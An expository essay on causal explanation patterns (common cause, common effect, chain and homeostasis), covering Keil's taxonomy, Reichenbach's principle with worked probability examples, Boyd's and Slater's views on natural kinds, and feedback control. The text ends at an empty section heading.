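# Common-cause, common-effect, chain and homeostatic explanations, and which of them people find natural

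## The four causal patterns and what it means to find one natural

A causal explanation accounts for something by naming what brought it about or what keeps it the way it is. These explanations can follow different patterns. In a common-cause explanation, one cause has several effects, and in a common-effect explanation, several causes produce one effect. In a chain, each event causes the next, and in a homeostatic explanation, a group of causes and effects sustain one another. Psychologists suspect that people take to some of these patterns more easily than others, but their tests do not all measure the same thing.

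Suppose a woman sees her doctor because she has gained weight, feels tired and has been in low spirits for months. The doctor may tell her that an underactive thyroid gland is causing all three complaints. This is a common-cause explanation, in which one cause produces two or more effects. Or the doctor may focus on the tiredness and attribute it to night shifts, a lack of iron and a new medicine. This is a common-effect explanation, in which two or more causes produce one effect. The doctor may also describe a linear chain, in which each event causes the next and nothing branches. For example, she hurt her knee and stopped running, so she gained weight. The weight disturbed her breathing at night, the broken sleep left her tired, and months of tiredness made her low.

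The doctor may also explain why the trouble persists rather than how it began. The patient is tired, so she moves less, which keeps her weight up. The weight disrupts her sleep, and bad sleep keeps her tired and low. This is causal homeostasis, a pattern in which interlocking causes and effects keep a set of properties together over time.

The symptoms alone don't single out one of these accounts. A blood test can narrow the choice by ruling out a thyroid problem, but more than one account can be true at once. For example, a thyroid problem may have started the symptoms that a circle of tiredness and inactivity now sustains. The choice also depends on what the doctor wants to explain (one complaint, all three, or their persistence), and it affects treatment. A doctor who blames the thyroid prescribes a hormone and expects all three complaints to improve together, while one who sees a self-sustaining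 circle will worry that relief from any one complaint won't last because the others will bring it back.

### Drawing causes as graphs

Researchers draw these patterns as causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on what else the diagram includes. If an arrow runs from the knee injury to the weight gain, adding the lost running as a step between them means replacing that arrow with two. In the thyroid explanation, three arrows leave the thyroid, one for each complaint. In the converging explanation, three arrows point to the tiredness, which is why researchers also call a common effect a collider. In a chain, each arrow starts where the previous one ends.

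*ClimateCause* (2026), a study of causal structures in climate reports, defines a causal chain as a directed path of at least three nodes. A node is any event or quantity in the graph, and a directed path follows the arrows forwards. A single cause and its single effect are therefore not a chain. In one of the study's example sentences, persistent barriers and region-specific barriers each hamper both the economic and the political feasibility of certain measures to limit climate change. The graph of this sentence has four nodes and four arrows but no chain, because every path ends after one step. Each kind of barrier is a common cause and each kind of feasibility is a common effect, so one sentence can contain two of the patterns as parts of a larger graph.

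### Keil's list

The list of four patterns comes from the psychologist Frank Keil's "Explanation and Understanding" (2006). *What does it mean to be an agent?* (Naidoo, 2023) restates them as the causal relations that explanations most commonly refer to, and gives the typical use of each.

Common-cause explanations are used mainly in diagnosis. For example, a bacterial infection produces many symptoms, and a computer virus produces many faults. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* uses the example of chicken pox, which causes both fever and spots. Someone who already knows that a child has chicken pox learns nothing more about the spots from the fever. Researchers call this property screening off.

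Common-effect explanations, in which several causes converge on one event, are typical of historical narrative. In a simpler example, either blown fuses or a power cut can put the lights out in a house. Learning that there was a power cut makes blown fuses less likely, an inference called explaining away. The pattern is disjunctive when any one cause is enough on its own, as here, and conjunctive when the effect needs all of its causes, as a fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark. The same subject matter can fit either a common-cause or a common-effect pattern. *Causal reasoning with mental models*, for example, illustrates the common cause with a disease that has several symptoms and the common effect with a disease that has three independent origins.

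Keil treats the linear chain as a degenerate case of both the common-cause and common-effect patterns, without the branching. A common cause with only one effect and a common effect with only one cause are both a single arrow, and a chain is a series of such arrows from one initial cause to one final effect.

Naidoo reports that causal homeostasis explains why certain properties endure as a stable set, rather than how a cause leads to effects over time. Keil regards it as fundamental to explanations of natural kinds, categories such as animal species that people take to exist in nature whether or not anyone names them. In birds, for example, light bones make flight easier, flight puts nests beyond the reach of many predators, and the young that survive inherit light bones. These features keep occurring together because each helps to preserve the others. *Causality from Bottom to Top* (2024),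 a survey of research on causality, uses the term slightly differently, to mean a system's tendency to resist outside disturbance.

These typical uses are loose. Historical narratives are supposed to follow the common-effect pattern, but Keil and Wilson (2000), in *Explanation and Cognition*, give an everyday example that explains the First World War by the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the chain of events that followed. They also describe a friend's job loss as a complex chain of events, but the events include a company's downsizing and its interaction with her age, ability and personality, which would look much more like a common effect on a graph. People evidently describe as a chain what they could equally draw as a common effect, so anyone who counts patterns in ordinary talk has to decide whether to count the pattern as told or the underlying causal structure.

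### What Keil says about difficulty

Keil also remarks that people follow some explanations easily and find others difficult and in that sense "unnatural". Naidoo reports this remark without citing a supporting experiment or saying which of the four patterns are difficult, so it is best read as a conjecture.

A few years earlier, Keil and Wilson had pointed out that people readily explain what happened to an individual by telling a story, even one with many steps, but struggle with scientific explanations that have far fewer. They suggested that telling and following stories is among the earliest human cognitive abilities, while explaining whole kinds of things by general principles is fairly recent. Many traditional explanations of nature are stories about individuals, such as how the leopard got its spots.

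The contrast is plausible, and it counts against the idea that the number of steps alone makes an explanation hard. But it doesn't show that people find the chain pattern itself natural. Unlike an account of why ice expands, a story about why two relatives no longer speak concerns particular people, has a familiar subject, and appeals to no general law. Any of these differences could make the story easier. To isolate the effect of the pattern, an experimenter would have to change only the causal pattern and hold the rest constant.

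### Pattern, stance and subject matter

Keil separates the causal pattern of an explanation from its stance and its domain, which vary with it. He takes the idea of stances from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An explainer who takes the mechanical stance considers only physical objects and their interactions. The design stance adds purposes and functions, and the intentional stance adds beliefs, desires and other mental states that govern behaviour. The domain is the explanation's subject matter, such as physics, biology or the social world.

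Any of the patterns can go with any stance. The patient's thyroid explanation is mechanical if the doctor talks about hormone molecules, and it belongs to the design stance if the doctor says the gland is failing at its job of regulating the body's use of energy. The graph is the same in both cases. An intentional common cause would be the woman's desire to save for a house, if it led her to take night shifts, cancel her gym membership and live on cheap food.

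A good causal pattern doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Keil and Wilson imagine an Aunt Edna who becomes giddy at Thanksgiving dinner. One explanation is that grapes fermented in France, the fermentation put alcohol in her wine, and the alcohol made her giddy. This causal chain is sound, but it doesn't help a family wondering why she drank so much. They want to know about her state of mind and that of the people around her. Keil and Wilson propose that the links of an explanation should all be of the same sort, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to specify which links are appropriate.

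The boundaries between domains are also blurry. An explanation of how the heart works starts in biology, but if someone keeps asking questions, it will extend into fluid dynamics, thermodynamics and even mental states. Still, subject matter affects which patterns people expect. Strickland, Silver and Keil (2016), in *The texture of causal construals*, asked adults how many things had probably caused events such as a house burning down or a teacher becoming depressed, and the estimates depended on whether the event was physical or psychological. They distinguish these broad expectations about the number and general type of causes from beliefs about specific structures, such as common causes and feedback loops. If an experimenter illustrates the chain with billiard balls and the common effect with a quarrel, a difference in the results may therefore come from the topic rather than the pattern.

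### Four meanings of "natural"

A pattern might count as natural because people choose explanations that have it, produce such explanations unprompted, reason with it accurately, or learn it easily. Researchers can measure each of these.

Choice is the simplest to test. The experimenter describes something that needs explaining, offers two or more explanations and asks which is best. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reviews such studies and concludes that children and adults favour simple and broad explanations, especially when they have no direct evidence about probabilities. But a preference for simplicity can look like a preference for a pattern. The thyroid explanation cites one cause and the converging explanation cites three, so a person who picks the thyroid explanation may prefer the branching pattern or may just prefer fewer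 causes.

Production is a stricter test, because people have to supply the explanation themselves. In one experiment, Strickland and colleagues asked participants to generate possible causes and effects of an event and to estimate how many there were. But production can badly underestimate what people understand. Keil and Wilson note that a five-year-old who is asked how something works will usually say "because" and then repeat what the thing does, although even three-year-olds reliably predict how objects and people will behave. Adults have a milder form of the same problem. They hear a complex explanation and are convinced by it but can't repeat it, though they recognise it among closely related ones.

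The explanations people produce may also reflect how little they know. Wilson and Keil argue in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* that everyday explanations are surprisingly shallow, using a car as their example. Most drivers can say little more than that the ignition switch, the battery and the engine are somehow connected. A better-informed driver might explain to a new one that the key sends energy from the battery to a starter motor, which turns the engine over. That explanation is roughly a chain, but perhaps only because it leaves out most of the machinery.

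Researchers usually judge accuracy against causal Bayes nets, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. They use the model to work out what someone who accepts a given graph ought to infer, then compare people's judgements with that inference. *Causal beliefs about depression in different cultural groups* reports that tests have mostly confirmed these predictions, but with Western students reasoning about artificial scenarios. The tests are therefore limited evidence of what people in general find natural.

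Ease of learning concerns how much evidence or teaching people need before they can use a pattern, and whether they keep using it afterwards. Explanations can help people learn. Keil and Wilson describe findings by the psychologist Gregory Murphy that people who can explain some features of a new category learn its other features more easily, including ones with no causal link to those they can explain. So a student who learns a category quickly may not have grasped every causal relation in it.

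These measures can give different results, as Wilson and Keil's examples of prediction and explanation show. Drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key without being able to explain why. With other people's behaviour, we often explain confidently the next day what we could never have predicted. Similarly, a person might prefer a common-cause explanation whenever one is available but draw the wrong conclusions from it, or might never mention a feedback loop unprompted but master the idea in an afternoon's teaching.

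No single kind of study covers all four. Experiments that ask participants to choose among supplied explanations measure choice, but participants who pick the common cause might never have thought of it themselves. Experiments that give people a finished graph and ask for probabilities measure accuracy, but don't show whether anyone would have drawn that graph. Interviews in which students explain how an ecosystem works record what they produce, but show how easily they learn only if the researcher returns after some teaching.

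## What common causes, common effects and chains predict

Researchers judge the accuracy of causal reasoning against probability theory, usually starting from a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out in *The Direction of Time* (1956).

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

Reichenbach began with coincidences, such as both lamps in a room suddenly going out, an example Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*. Both bulbs could have burned out at the same moment, but that is so improbable that we look for a blown fuse instead.

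Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). According to Reichenbach's principle, if A and B are correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause C that meets four conditions (the vertical bar means "given"):

- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
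- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two conditions express screening off. A and B are independent both among cases where C is present and among cases where C is absent. The other two conditions require C to make each effect more likely.

These four conditions are enough to produce the correlation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) points out. Hofer-Szabó derives its exact size. The amount by which P(A and B) exceeds P(A) × P(B) is

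P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)].

If C is always present, P(not C) is zero and so is the whole product. A cause that never varies therefore can't make its effects correlate, however strongly it produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* uses this point against the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who had presented the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms as a common-cause argument. Atoms are always present, so they can't produce a correlation in this sense.

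### A common cause in numbers

The doctor's thyroid explanation shows how the principle works. Suppose that 2,000 of every 10,000 patients have an underactive thyroid, so P(C) = 0.2. Suppose also that tiredness and weight gain each have a probability of 0.8 in patients with the condition and 0.1 in patients without it. (All the medical figures here are invented.)

Of the 2,000 patients with the condition, 1,600 are tired, and 1,280 of those have also gained weight. Of the 8,000 without it, 800 are tired, and only 80 of those have gained weight. That makes 2,400 tired patients, or 0.24 of the total, and by the same arithmetic 0.24 of all patients have gained weight. But among the tired patients, 1,360 out of 2,400 have gained weight, or about 0.57. Tiredness raises the probability of weight gain in this example because it is evidence of a thyroid problem, not because it causes weight gain.

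Now suppose a blood test confirms the thyroid problem. The probability of weight gain is then 0.8, whether or not the patient is tired. If the test rules the problem out, the probability is 0.1, again regardless of tiredness.

### The Markov condition and the chain

The causal Markov condition extends screening off to causal graphs of any size, provided they contain no loops. Once you know a variable's direct causes, nothing else in the graph except its effects helps you predict it. In the thyroid graph, someone who knows the state of the thyroid can ignore tiredness when predicting weight. The condition also implies that two causes with no arrow between them and no common cause are independent.

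The condition applies to chains as well. In part of the earlier story, a knee injury leads to weight gain, which leads to broken sleep. Suppose that each later event has a probability of 0.8 if the event before it happened and 0.1 if it didn't. After an injury, broken sleep can occur with or without weight gain, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. Without an injury, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Once the doctor knows that the patient has gained weight, the probability of broken sleep is 0.8 with or without the injury.

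The first event in a chain also predicts the last one less well as the chain gets longer. With one link, the first event raises the probability of the next from 0.1 to 0.8, a difference of 0.7. With two links the difference is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and with three it is about 0.34. A story with many steps may be easy to follow, but its first event is a poor predictor of its last unless each link is nearly certain.

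A chain and a common cause imply the same independencies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In both, the outer variables are correlated but become independent once we know the state of the middle one. The thyroid figures would also fit a chain in which tiredness causes thyroid disease, which in turn causes weight gain. The probability of thyroid disease would then have to be about 0.67 in tired patients and 0.05 in the rest, and every combination of the three would be as common as before. Observation alone can't separate these two graphs, but an experiment could, because if tiredness caused thyroid disease, keeping people rested would prevent it.

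If people draw different conclusions from a chain and a common cause with matching probabilities, the mathematics of the two patterns can't explain the difference.

### When a common cause fails to screen off

The figure of 0.8 in the thyroid example holds only if the graph leaves out no other common cause. Frank Arntzenius shows why in *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Harry and Johnny, two commuters who don't know each other, usually take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Both dislike full trains and like dining cars, so they tend to take or skip the same train. Knowing that the train is full doesn't remove the correlation, because the dining car still influences both men. Only the crowding and the dining car together screen off one man's choice from the other's.

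The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised a more basic difficulty. She imagined a factory whose process produces a useful chemical with a probability of 0.8, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical. When the process runs, the chemical and the pollutant occur together with a probability of 0.8, not the 0.64 that screening off requires. The process causes both, but it doesn't produce them independently. Clark Glymour, another philosopher of science, objected that no such factory exists. His objection works if the principle is a generalisation about the actual world, but not if it is meant to follow from the concept of a cause.

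In quantum physics, measurements on pairs of entangled particles are correlated in a way that no earlier state of their source could screen off, at least on some very plausible assumptions. In everyday reasoning, someone told that a disease causes two symptoms may suspect a second shared cause, or may assume that the disease produces either both symptoms or neither. On either assumption, they would be right to treat one symptom as evidence of the other even after learning that the disease is present. Experimenters who count this answer as an error (a Markov violation) are assuming that participants accept the causal graph exactly as drawn, which has to be tested experimentally.

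### Two causes of one effect

When two causes share a common effect, they start out independent and become related once someone observes the effect. Suppose that, in a population of 10,000, 2,000 people work nights and 2,000 lack iron, independently of each other, so that 400 people do both. Each cause produces tiredness with a probability of 0.8, and nothing else produces it. Of the 1,600 people who only work nights, 1,280 are tired, as are 1,280 of the 1,600 who only lack iron. People with both causes avoid tiredness only if both causes fail to produce it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 384 of these 400 people are tired.

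That makes 2,944 tired people, and 1,664 of them lack iron. Learning that a woman is tired therefore raises the probability that she lacks iron from 0.2 to about 0.57. If the doctor then learns that she works nights, the probability drops to 384 out of the 1,664 tired night workers, or about 0.23, a drop known as explaining away. It doesn't fall back to 0.2 because someone with both causes is a little more likely to be tired than someone who only works nights. If she doesn't work nights, she must lack iron, since nothing else in the example could have made her tired.

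The same arithmetic can mislead anyone who studies only people with the effect. In a clinic for tired patients, every patient who doesn't work nights would lack iron, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who do. Night work would appear to protect against iron deficiency, although the two are unrelated in the population. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives a similar example in which anxiety and body weight both raise blood pressure. Among people with the same blood pressure, the more anxious will tend to weigh less.

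Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *As Time Goes By*, a paper on Reichenbach's theory of time, suggests that he rediscovered the paradox and that it threatened his theory. He responded by adding a rule that an effect can never explain an association between its causes. In another of his examples, several actors fall ill after sharing a meal, and the theatre has to cancel the show. The bad food explains why they fell ill together, but the cancellation doesn't, even though it is just as closely connected with their illnesses.

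### When the effect needs both causes

Explaining away depends on how the causes combine. The tiredness example is disjunctive, meaning that either cause alone can produce the effect. If an effect is conjunctive and occurs only when both causes are present, observing it proves that both were present, so learning about one gives no new information about the other.

Now suppose that the effect can also have other sources, so that its probability is 0.8 when both causes are present and 0.1 otherwise. Each cause again has a probability of 0.2. Observing the effect raises the probability of either cause to about 0.38, and learning that the other cause was present raises it further, to about 0.67. For example, an investigator who finds fuel at the scene of a fire has more reason to look for a spark, because fuel without a spark wouldn't have made a fire likely.

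If the effect doesn't occur in the conjunctive example, each cause has a probability of about 0.17, and learning that the other cause was present lowers this to about 0.05. If there was fuel but no fire, there probably wasn't a spark. In the disjunctive example, if the person isn't tired, a lack of iron is improbable (about 0.05), and learning that they work nights doesn't change that probability.

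A causal graph with two arrows pointing at one effect doesn't show which of these cases applies, and other cases are possible. Papineau takes an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which a bell rings if two fair coins land the same way up. When you hear the bell, each coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. But if you also see that one coin is heads, you know the other is too. Both coins cause the ringing, but neither is correlated with it. The example violates the faithfulness condition, the assumption that causally connected variables are correlated. The Markov condition doesn't guarantee such correlations, because it only implies that certain variables are independent.

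The common effect is the easiest of the three patterns to recognise from data. Suppose two variables are independent but become dependent after controlling for a third. Only one graph of the three variables implies exactly that result, the one with an arrow from each of the first two to the third. Computer programs that infer causes from statistics search for this result.

### From a coincidence to a common cause

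Detectives and doctors often have to reason from a coincidence to its likely cause, rather than from a known graph to probabilities. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Hofer-Szabó quotes, gives the example of several middle-aged women in different parts of the country who married, insured their lives in favour of their husbands and then died in the bath. The common cause was a Mr Smith, who was hanged. In *Common Cause Explanation* (1984), Sober names Russell, Reichenbach and Salmon as defenders of the idea that we should explain matching events by a common cause rather than by chance.

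The article *Common Cause Abduction* gives three arguments for preferring a common cause to separate causes, and accepts that each can fail.

One argument for explaining a correlation by a common cause appeals to screening off. The common cause accounts for each effect in a way that leaves nothing further to explain about their occurring together. Separate causes can do this too if they are themselves correlated, but we would then want to know why those causes go together. A more serious problem is that a common cause may not screen off its effects. If exposure to a germ causes an infection and the infection causes two symptoms, someone who knows only about the exposure can't be sure that the person became infected, so one symptom is still evidence of the other.

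Another argument uses likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. Suppose that each lamp's bulb burns out on one evening in a thousand, and that a fuse, if the lamps share one, also blows on one evening in a thousand. Two lamps with nothing in common will then both fail on about one evening in a million, while two lamps on the same fuse will do so on about one evening in a thousand. The double failure therefore favours a shared fuse by about a thousand to one. To find the probability that the lamps share a fuse, we must also use Bayes' theorem to take account of how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. If the lamps appear to run on their own batteries, and the odds against a shared fuse were a million to one before the double failure, they are still about a thousand to one afterwards.

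The remaining argument is that one cause is simpler than two. *Common Cause Abduction* supports this by pointing out that two independent events are less likely to occur together than either one is to occur. This is true, but the common cause isn't one of the two separate causes. A blown fuse is a different event from a burnt-out bulb and has its own probability. If the fuse blew on only one evening in ten million, two burnt-out bulbs would be ten times as probable as one blown fuse. The article concludes that simplicity should decide only when the weightier considerations are evenly balanced.

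In the thyroid example, the diagnosis depends heavily on the prior probability. If one patient in five has a thyroid problem, the probability that a patient who is tired and has gained weight has one is about 0.94. If only one in a hundred had it, with everything else the same, the probability would be about 0.39, and the two complaints would more likely have arisen separately. Separate causes are the better inference when the common cause is rare and the effects are common enough to coincide without it.

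Some coincidences are similarities rather than correlations, and Reichenbach's principle doesn't cover them. The main example in *Common Cause Abduction* is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at a Vienna hospital in the 1840s. His colleague Kolletschka died after a scalpel punctured his finger during an autopsy, with the same symptoms as women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis inferred that matter from corpses had entered the blood in both cases. The article describes this as explaining a correlation, but Semmelweis had noticed a similarity between one man's death and the deaths of many women. *Common Confusions* points out that the principle also doesn't cover the bones of human hands, bat wings and whale fins, which are so alike that biologists infer a common ancestor. These inferences can be good, but they need support from something other than Reichenbach's four conditions.

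### Sea levels and bread prices

The best-known objection to the principle comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001), he supposes that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen steadily for two centuries. He argues that the two quantities are correlated even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. In his eight years of made-up figures, both quantities are below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four. The probability that both are above average in a given year is therefore 0.5, whereas independence would make it 0.25.

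One reply is that this isn't the relevant kind of correlation. The economist Kevin Hoover argues that steadily rising figures show an association in the sample but not a correlation in the underlying probabilities. Each year's sea level depends on the year before, so eight years of data are not eight independent draws. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many standard examples of the principle have the same feature. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so a rule that excludes the Venice case may also exclude the theatre case.

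Arntzenius suggests applying the principle to changes from one time to the next. Given last year's bread price, this year's price is independent of the sea level, so no correlation remains for a common cause to explain. This seems the most useful reply in practice, because an investigator can check whether bread prices jumped in the same years as the sea level. If they did, a common cause would be worth looking for.

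San Pedro, in a reassessment also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, considers a more formal reply to the counterexample. Mathematicians have proved that for any finite set of correlations it is possible to add events that satisfy all four of Reichenbach's conditions. In Sober's data, the event "this year is later than average" satisfies them. Given that a year is one of the later ones, both quantities are certain to be above average, so the correlation disappears. But San Pedro finds it hard to understand a date as a cause, and is more inclined to say that the correlation merely reflects the passage of time and needs no causal explanation. And if a suitable event can always be added mathematically, no correlation could refute the principle unless its defenders also specify what kind of event counts as a cause.

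The dispute isn't settled. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to defuse the example and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and he reformulates the principle as a fallible rule of evidence. Sober advises giving up the principle and comparing likelihoods instead. Two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated whether or not they have a common cause, so their correlation is little evidence of one, and we have to decide the question from what we already know about the sea and the price of bread.

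## How homeostasis works and why it is hard to draw as causes and effects

In causal homeostasis, the arrows lead back to where they started, so the usual rules for causal graphs don't apply to it directly. Common-cause, common-effect and chain explanations have no such loops. The word "homeostasis" also has two meanings, one from physiology and one from the philosophy of natural kinds.

### Two meanings of homeostasis

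The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1929 for the way organisms keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within a range while their surroundings change. Weinberger notes in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025) that Cannon chose the prefix "homeo" (similar) over "homo" (same) because he knew that these quantities fluctuate. Much of this regulation works by negative feedback, a loop in which a change in a quantity sets off effects that oppose the change. For example, when a person's body temperature falls, they shiver, which produces heat.

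The philosopher Richard Boyd gave the word its other meaning in work published from the late 1980s on. He used "homeostatic property cluster" for a set of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Keil's category, as Naidoo describes it, covers Boyd's meaning, because a set of properties can endure without any quantity returning to a target. For example, birds' light bones and their ability to fly support each other without anything that works like a thermostat.

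The two kinds of homeostasis can even involve opposite kinds of feedback. The patient's circle of tiredness and inactivity is positive feedback, because each change leads to more change in the same direction. The circle fits Keil's category because it keeps her complaints occurring together, but it doesn't regulate anything.

Homeostatic regulation and homeostatic property clusters overlap in living things. For example, negative feedback maintains a steady body temperature, which is one of the typical properties of mammals. Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, quotes the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who reads Boyd as suggesting that the way organisms maintain themselves could be a model for all natural kinds. On this reading, the properties of a kind "work to maintain and reinforce each other", even when the environment changes. But regulation keeps one quantity steady in one animal over time, whereas a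 property cluster is a set of properties that occur together in many animals.

### Boyd's property clusters

Boyd's account was an alternative to the idea that every natural kind has an essence. As Slater explains in *Natural Kindness* (2015), an essence is a common cause of a kind's familiar properties. On this view, water has its familiar properties because of its molecular structure. Biological species don't fit this model well, because they don't seem to have an internal property that could serve as an essence.

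Boyd defines a kind by a cluster of properties that often occur together and by the mechanisms that make them do so. A member can lack some of the properties. An ostrich, for example, is a bird but cannot fly. For species, the mechanisms he lists include interbreeding within a population, reproductive isolation from other populations, shared selection pressures and limits on how an organism can develop.

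The mechanisms are meant to justify inferring some properties from others. Slater illustrates the problem with relying on accidental patterns using the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a roulette wheel that lands on red fifty times in a row. If we know the wheel is unbiased, the run is an accident and we can't use it to predict the next spin. Likewise, if feathers and beaks went together only by accident, seeing feathers would give us no reason to expect a beak.

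Boyd's definition is compatible with more than one causal pattern. The mechanism may be a common cause that produces each property separately, or the properties may sustain one another in a loop. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, report that Boyd allowed the mechanism to be internal or external and to involve one cause or several. They also describe an objection by the philosopher Carl Craver, who pointed out that one initial cause can lead to different disease processes, as in late-stage syphilis, and that different initial causes can lead to the same process. A doctor might therefore group cases by initial cause when the aim is prevention and by disease process when the aim is treatment. Boyd's account is about what kinds are, and experiments are needed to find out whether people's concepts of kinds have the same structure.

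### Does a kind need a mechanism?

Slater argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for a natural kind.

To show that a homeostatic mechanism isn't sufficient, Slater describes a guest room with its own thermostat. If the wiring is unreliable, the thermostat is still a homeostatic mechanism, but the guests will complain about the temperature. Even if it happens to work throughout their stay, it doesn't fully explain why the room stayed comfortable, because we would also need to know why it didn't fail. Slater then imagines a robot that switches the thermostat back on whenever it cuts out, but the robot's reliability needs explaining too. A mechanism can support predictions about a kind only if the mechanism is stable enough.

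Slater first uses elementary particles to argue that a mechanism isn't necessary. Every up quark has the same spin, charge and mass, and perhaps no mechanism holds these properties together. Boyd's supporters can reply that they never meant to cover physics, so Slater turns to species. Two kinds of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but don't interbreed, so interbreeding can't explain the properties they share. Other philosophers have suggested that shared ancestry explains part of the resemblance. Slater accepts that ancestry matters but denies that it is homeostatic, since the shared properties may have lasted only because nothing disrupted them. A causal graph of this explanation would show the ancestor as a common cause of the shared properties, rather than a loop.

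He also imagines a species of bird in which short and long beaks are both more useful than medium ones. Natural selection is dividing the species, yet an ecologist who studies it for a few years can still rely on its typical properties. One could reply that reproduction holds the species together by copying traits from parents to offspring. Slater finds this ad hoc, because the copying is also inaccurate enough to supply the variation that selection works on.

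Slater's alternative is the stable property cluster, which keeps Boyd's clusters but doesn't require a mechanism. He compares the properties to a clique of five friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there too, however long they stay. A cluster has this "cliquish" stability if an individual with some of the properties probably has the whole cluster, and this would still be true if relevant circumstances were different. Which circumstances are relevant depends on the field. An ecologist needs a cluster that would survive a rise in the number of predators, but can ignore what would have happened if the species had evolved differently millions of years ago.

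Onishi and Serpico suggest that Slater's objections may work only against a strict notion of mechanism, in which organised parts together do something they couldn't do separately. They add that Boyd accepted in 1999 that some clusters hold together without a mechanism. Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, uses a looser causal notion and treats a kind's properties as causes and effects of one another in recurring processes. Onishi and Serpico think this still leaves classification partly dependent on the investigator's interests. But they find Slater's account "too slender", because some scientific inferences rely on knowledge of the underlying process. For example, a doctor who knows only that certain symptoms usually occur together can't work out which of them will improve if a drug blocks one step in the disease.

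Lemeire's *The causal structure of natural kinds* likewise argues that cluster theories explain why kinds support predictions but account for only part of what makes kinds useful. Serpico and Guala's more recent *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (2025) proposes shifting attention from the properties that members of a kind have in common to the pattern of change they share. This approach might suit butterflies, which have very different properties as caterpillars and as adults.

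Slater makes a good case against building a mechanism into the definition of every kind, but his argument doesn't make homeostatic explanations redundant. We still need causes, such as mutual support among the features or a shared ancestor, to explain why the features of birds form a stable cluster.

### Why simple feedback misses its target

A small example shows how negative feedback works in practice. Suppose that a person's temperature, T, changes at each step by k(37 − T) + d. The first part is the heating that feedback supplies, which is proportional to how far T has fallen below 37°C, and k is the strength of the feedback. The second part, d, is a disturbance. Let k be 0.5 and let d be −2, so that cold surroundings remove two degrees at every step. (These figures are far too large for a real body, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

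At 37°C the error is zero, so there is no heating and the temperature drops to 35. The error is now 2, which produces one degree of heating against two degrees of cooling, so the temperature drops to 34. It then falls to 33.5 and 33.25, and settles at 33, where the error is 4 and the feedback supplies exactly the two degrees that the cold removes.

The temperature can't settle at 37 because the heating would then be zero while the cooling continued. It settles at 37 + d/k instead. Stronger feedback narrows the gap, so with k = 1 the temperature settles at 35. But if k is 2 or more, each correction overshoots so far that the temperature never settles, which means no value of k in this example can make it settle as high as 36.

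Weinberger makes the same argument about the Watt governor, a device that regulated steam engines. Two balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve further. If someone connects another loom to the engine, it needs more steam. The valve can stay further open only if the balls hang lower, so the engine must run slightly more slowly, although textbooks often describe the governor as keeping its speed constant. Without this small change in speed, the governor couldn't respond to the extra load.

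Engineers call this proportional control. They can remove the remaining error by adding integral control, which responds to the accumulated total of past errors. Suppose the heating in the example includes an extra 0.1 times that total. The temperature falls to about 34.1, then climbs to 35.1 after six steps, 36.4 after ten and 36.9 after fifteen, and settles at 37. By then the total is 20, which supplies two degrees of heating per step even though the current error is zero. Cruise control in cars works this way, and Weinberger reports that engineers didn't achieve this type of control until the 1920s.

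The table shows where the temperature settles at three levels of cooling.

| Cooling per step | Simple feedback settles at | With accumulated error | Heating per step once settled (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 37° | 37° | 0° |
| 1° | 35° | 37° | 1° |
| 2° | 33° | 37° | 2° |

Both controllers eventually match the heating to the cooling, but only integral control also restores the original temperature. Weinberger thinks this matching is the governor's more important function, because it adjusts the steam supply to the engine's workload. He sees a similar function in the body, where temperature and blood pressure vary with sleep and activity as energy needs change. Some physiologists call this kind of regulation allostasis. It can also anticipate a need, as when insulin rises before a meal.

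People often attribute setpoints, or target values, to regulated systems. Weinberger also concludes that an integral controller has a setpoint in a good sense, because it has to keep track of its distance from a target, but that a proportional controller does not. In the example, 0.5(37 − T) − 2 equals 0.5(33 − T), so someone who saw only the temperatures couldn't tell a target of 37 with cooling from a target of 33 without it. The argument doesn't rule out negative feedback holding a precise setpoint, because integral control is also negative feedback.

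### Turning a loop into a graph

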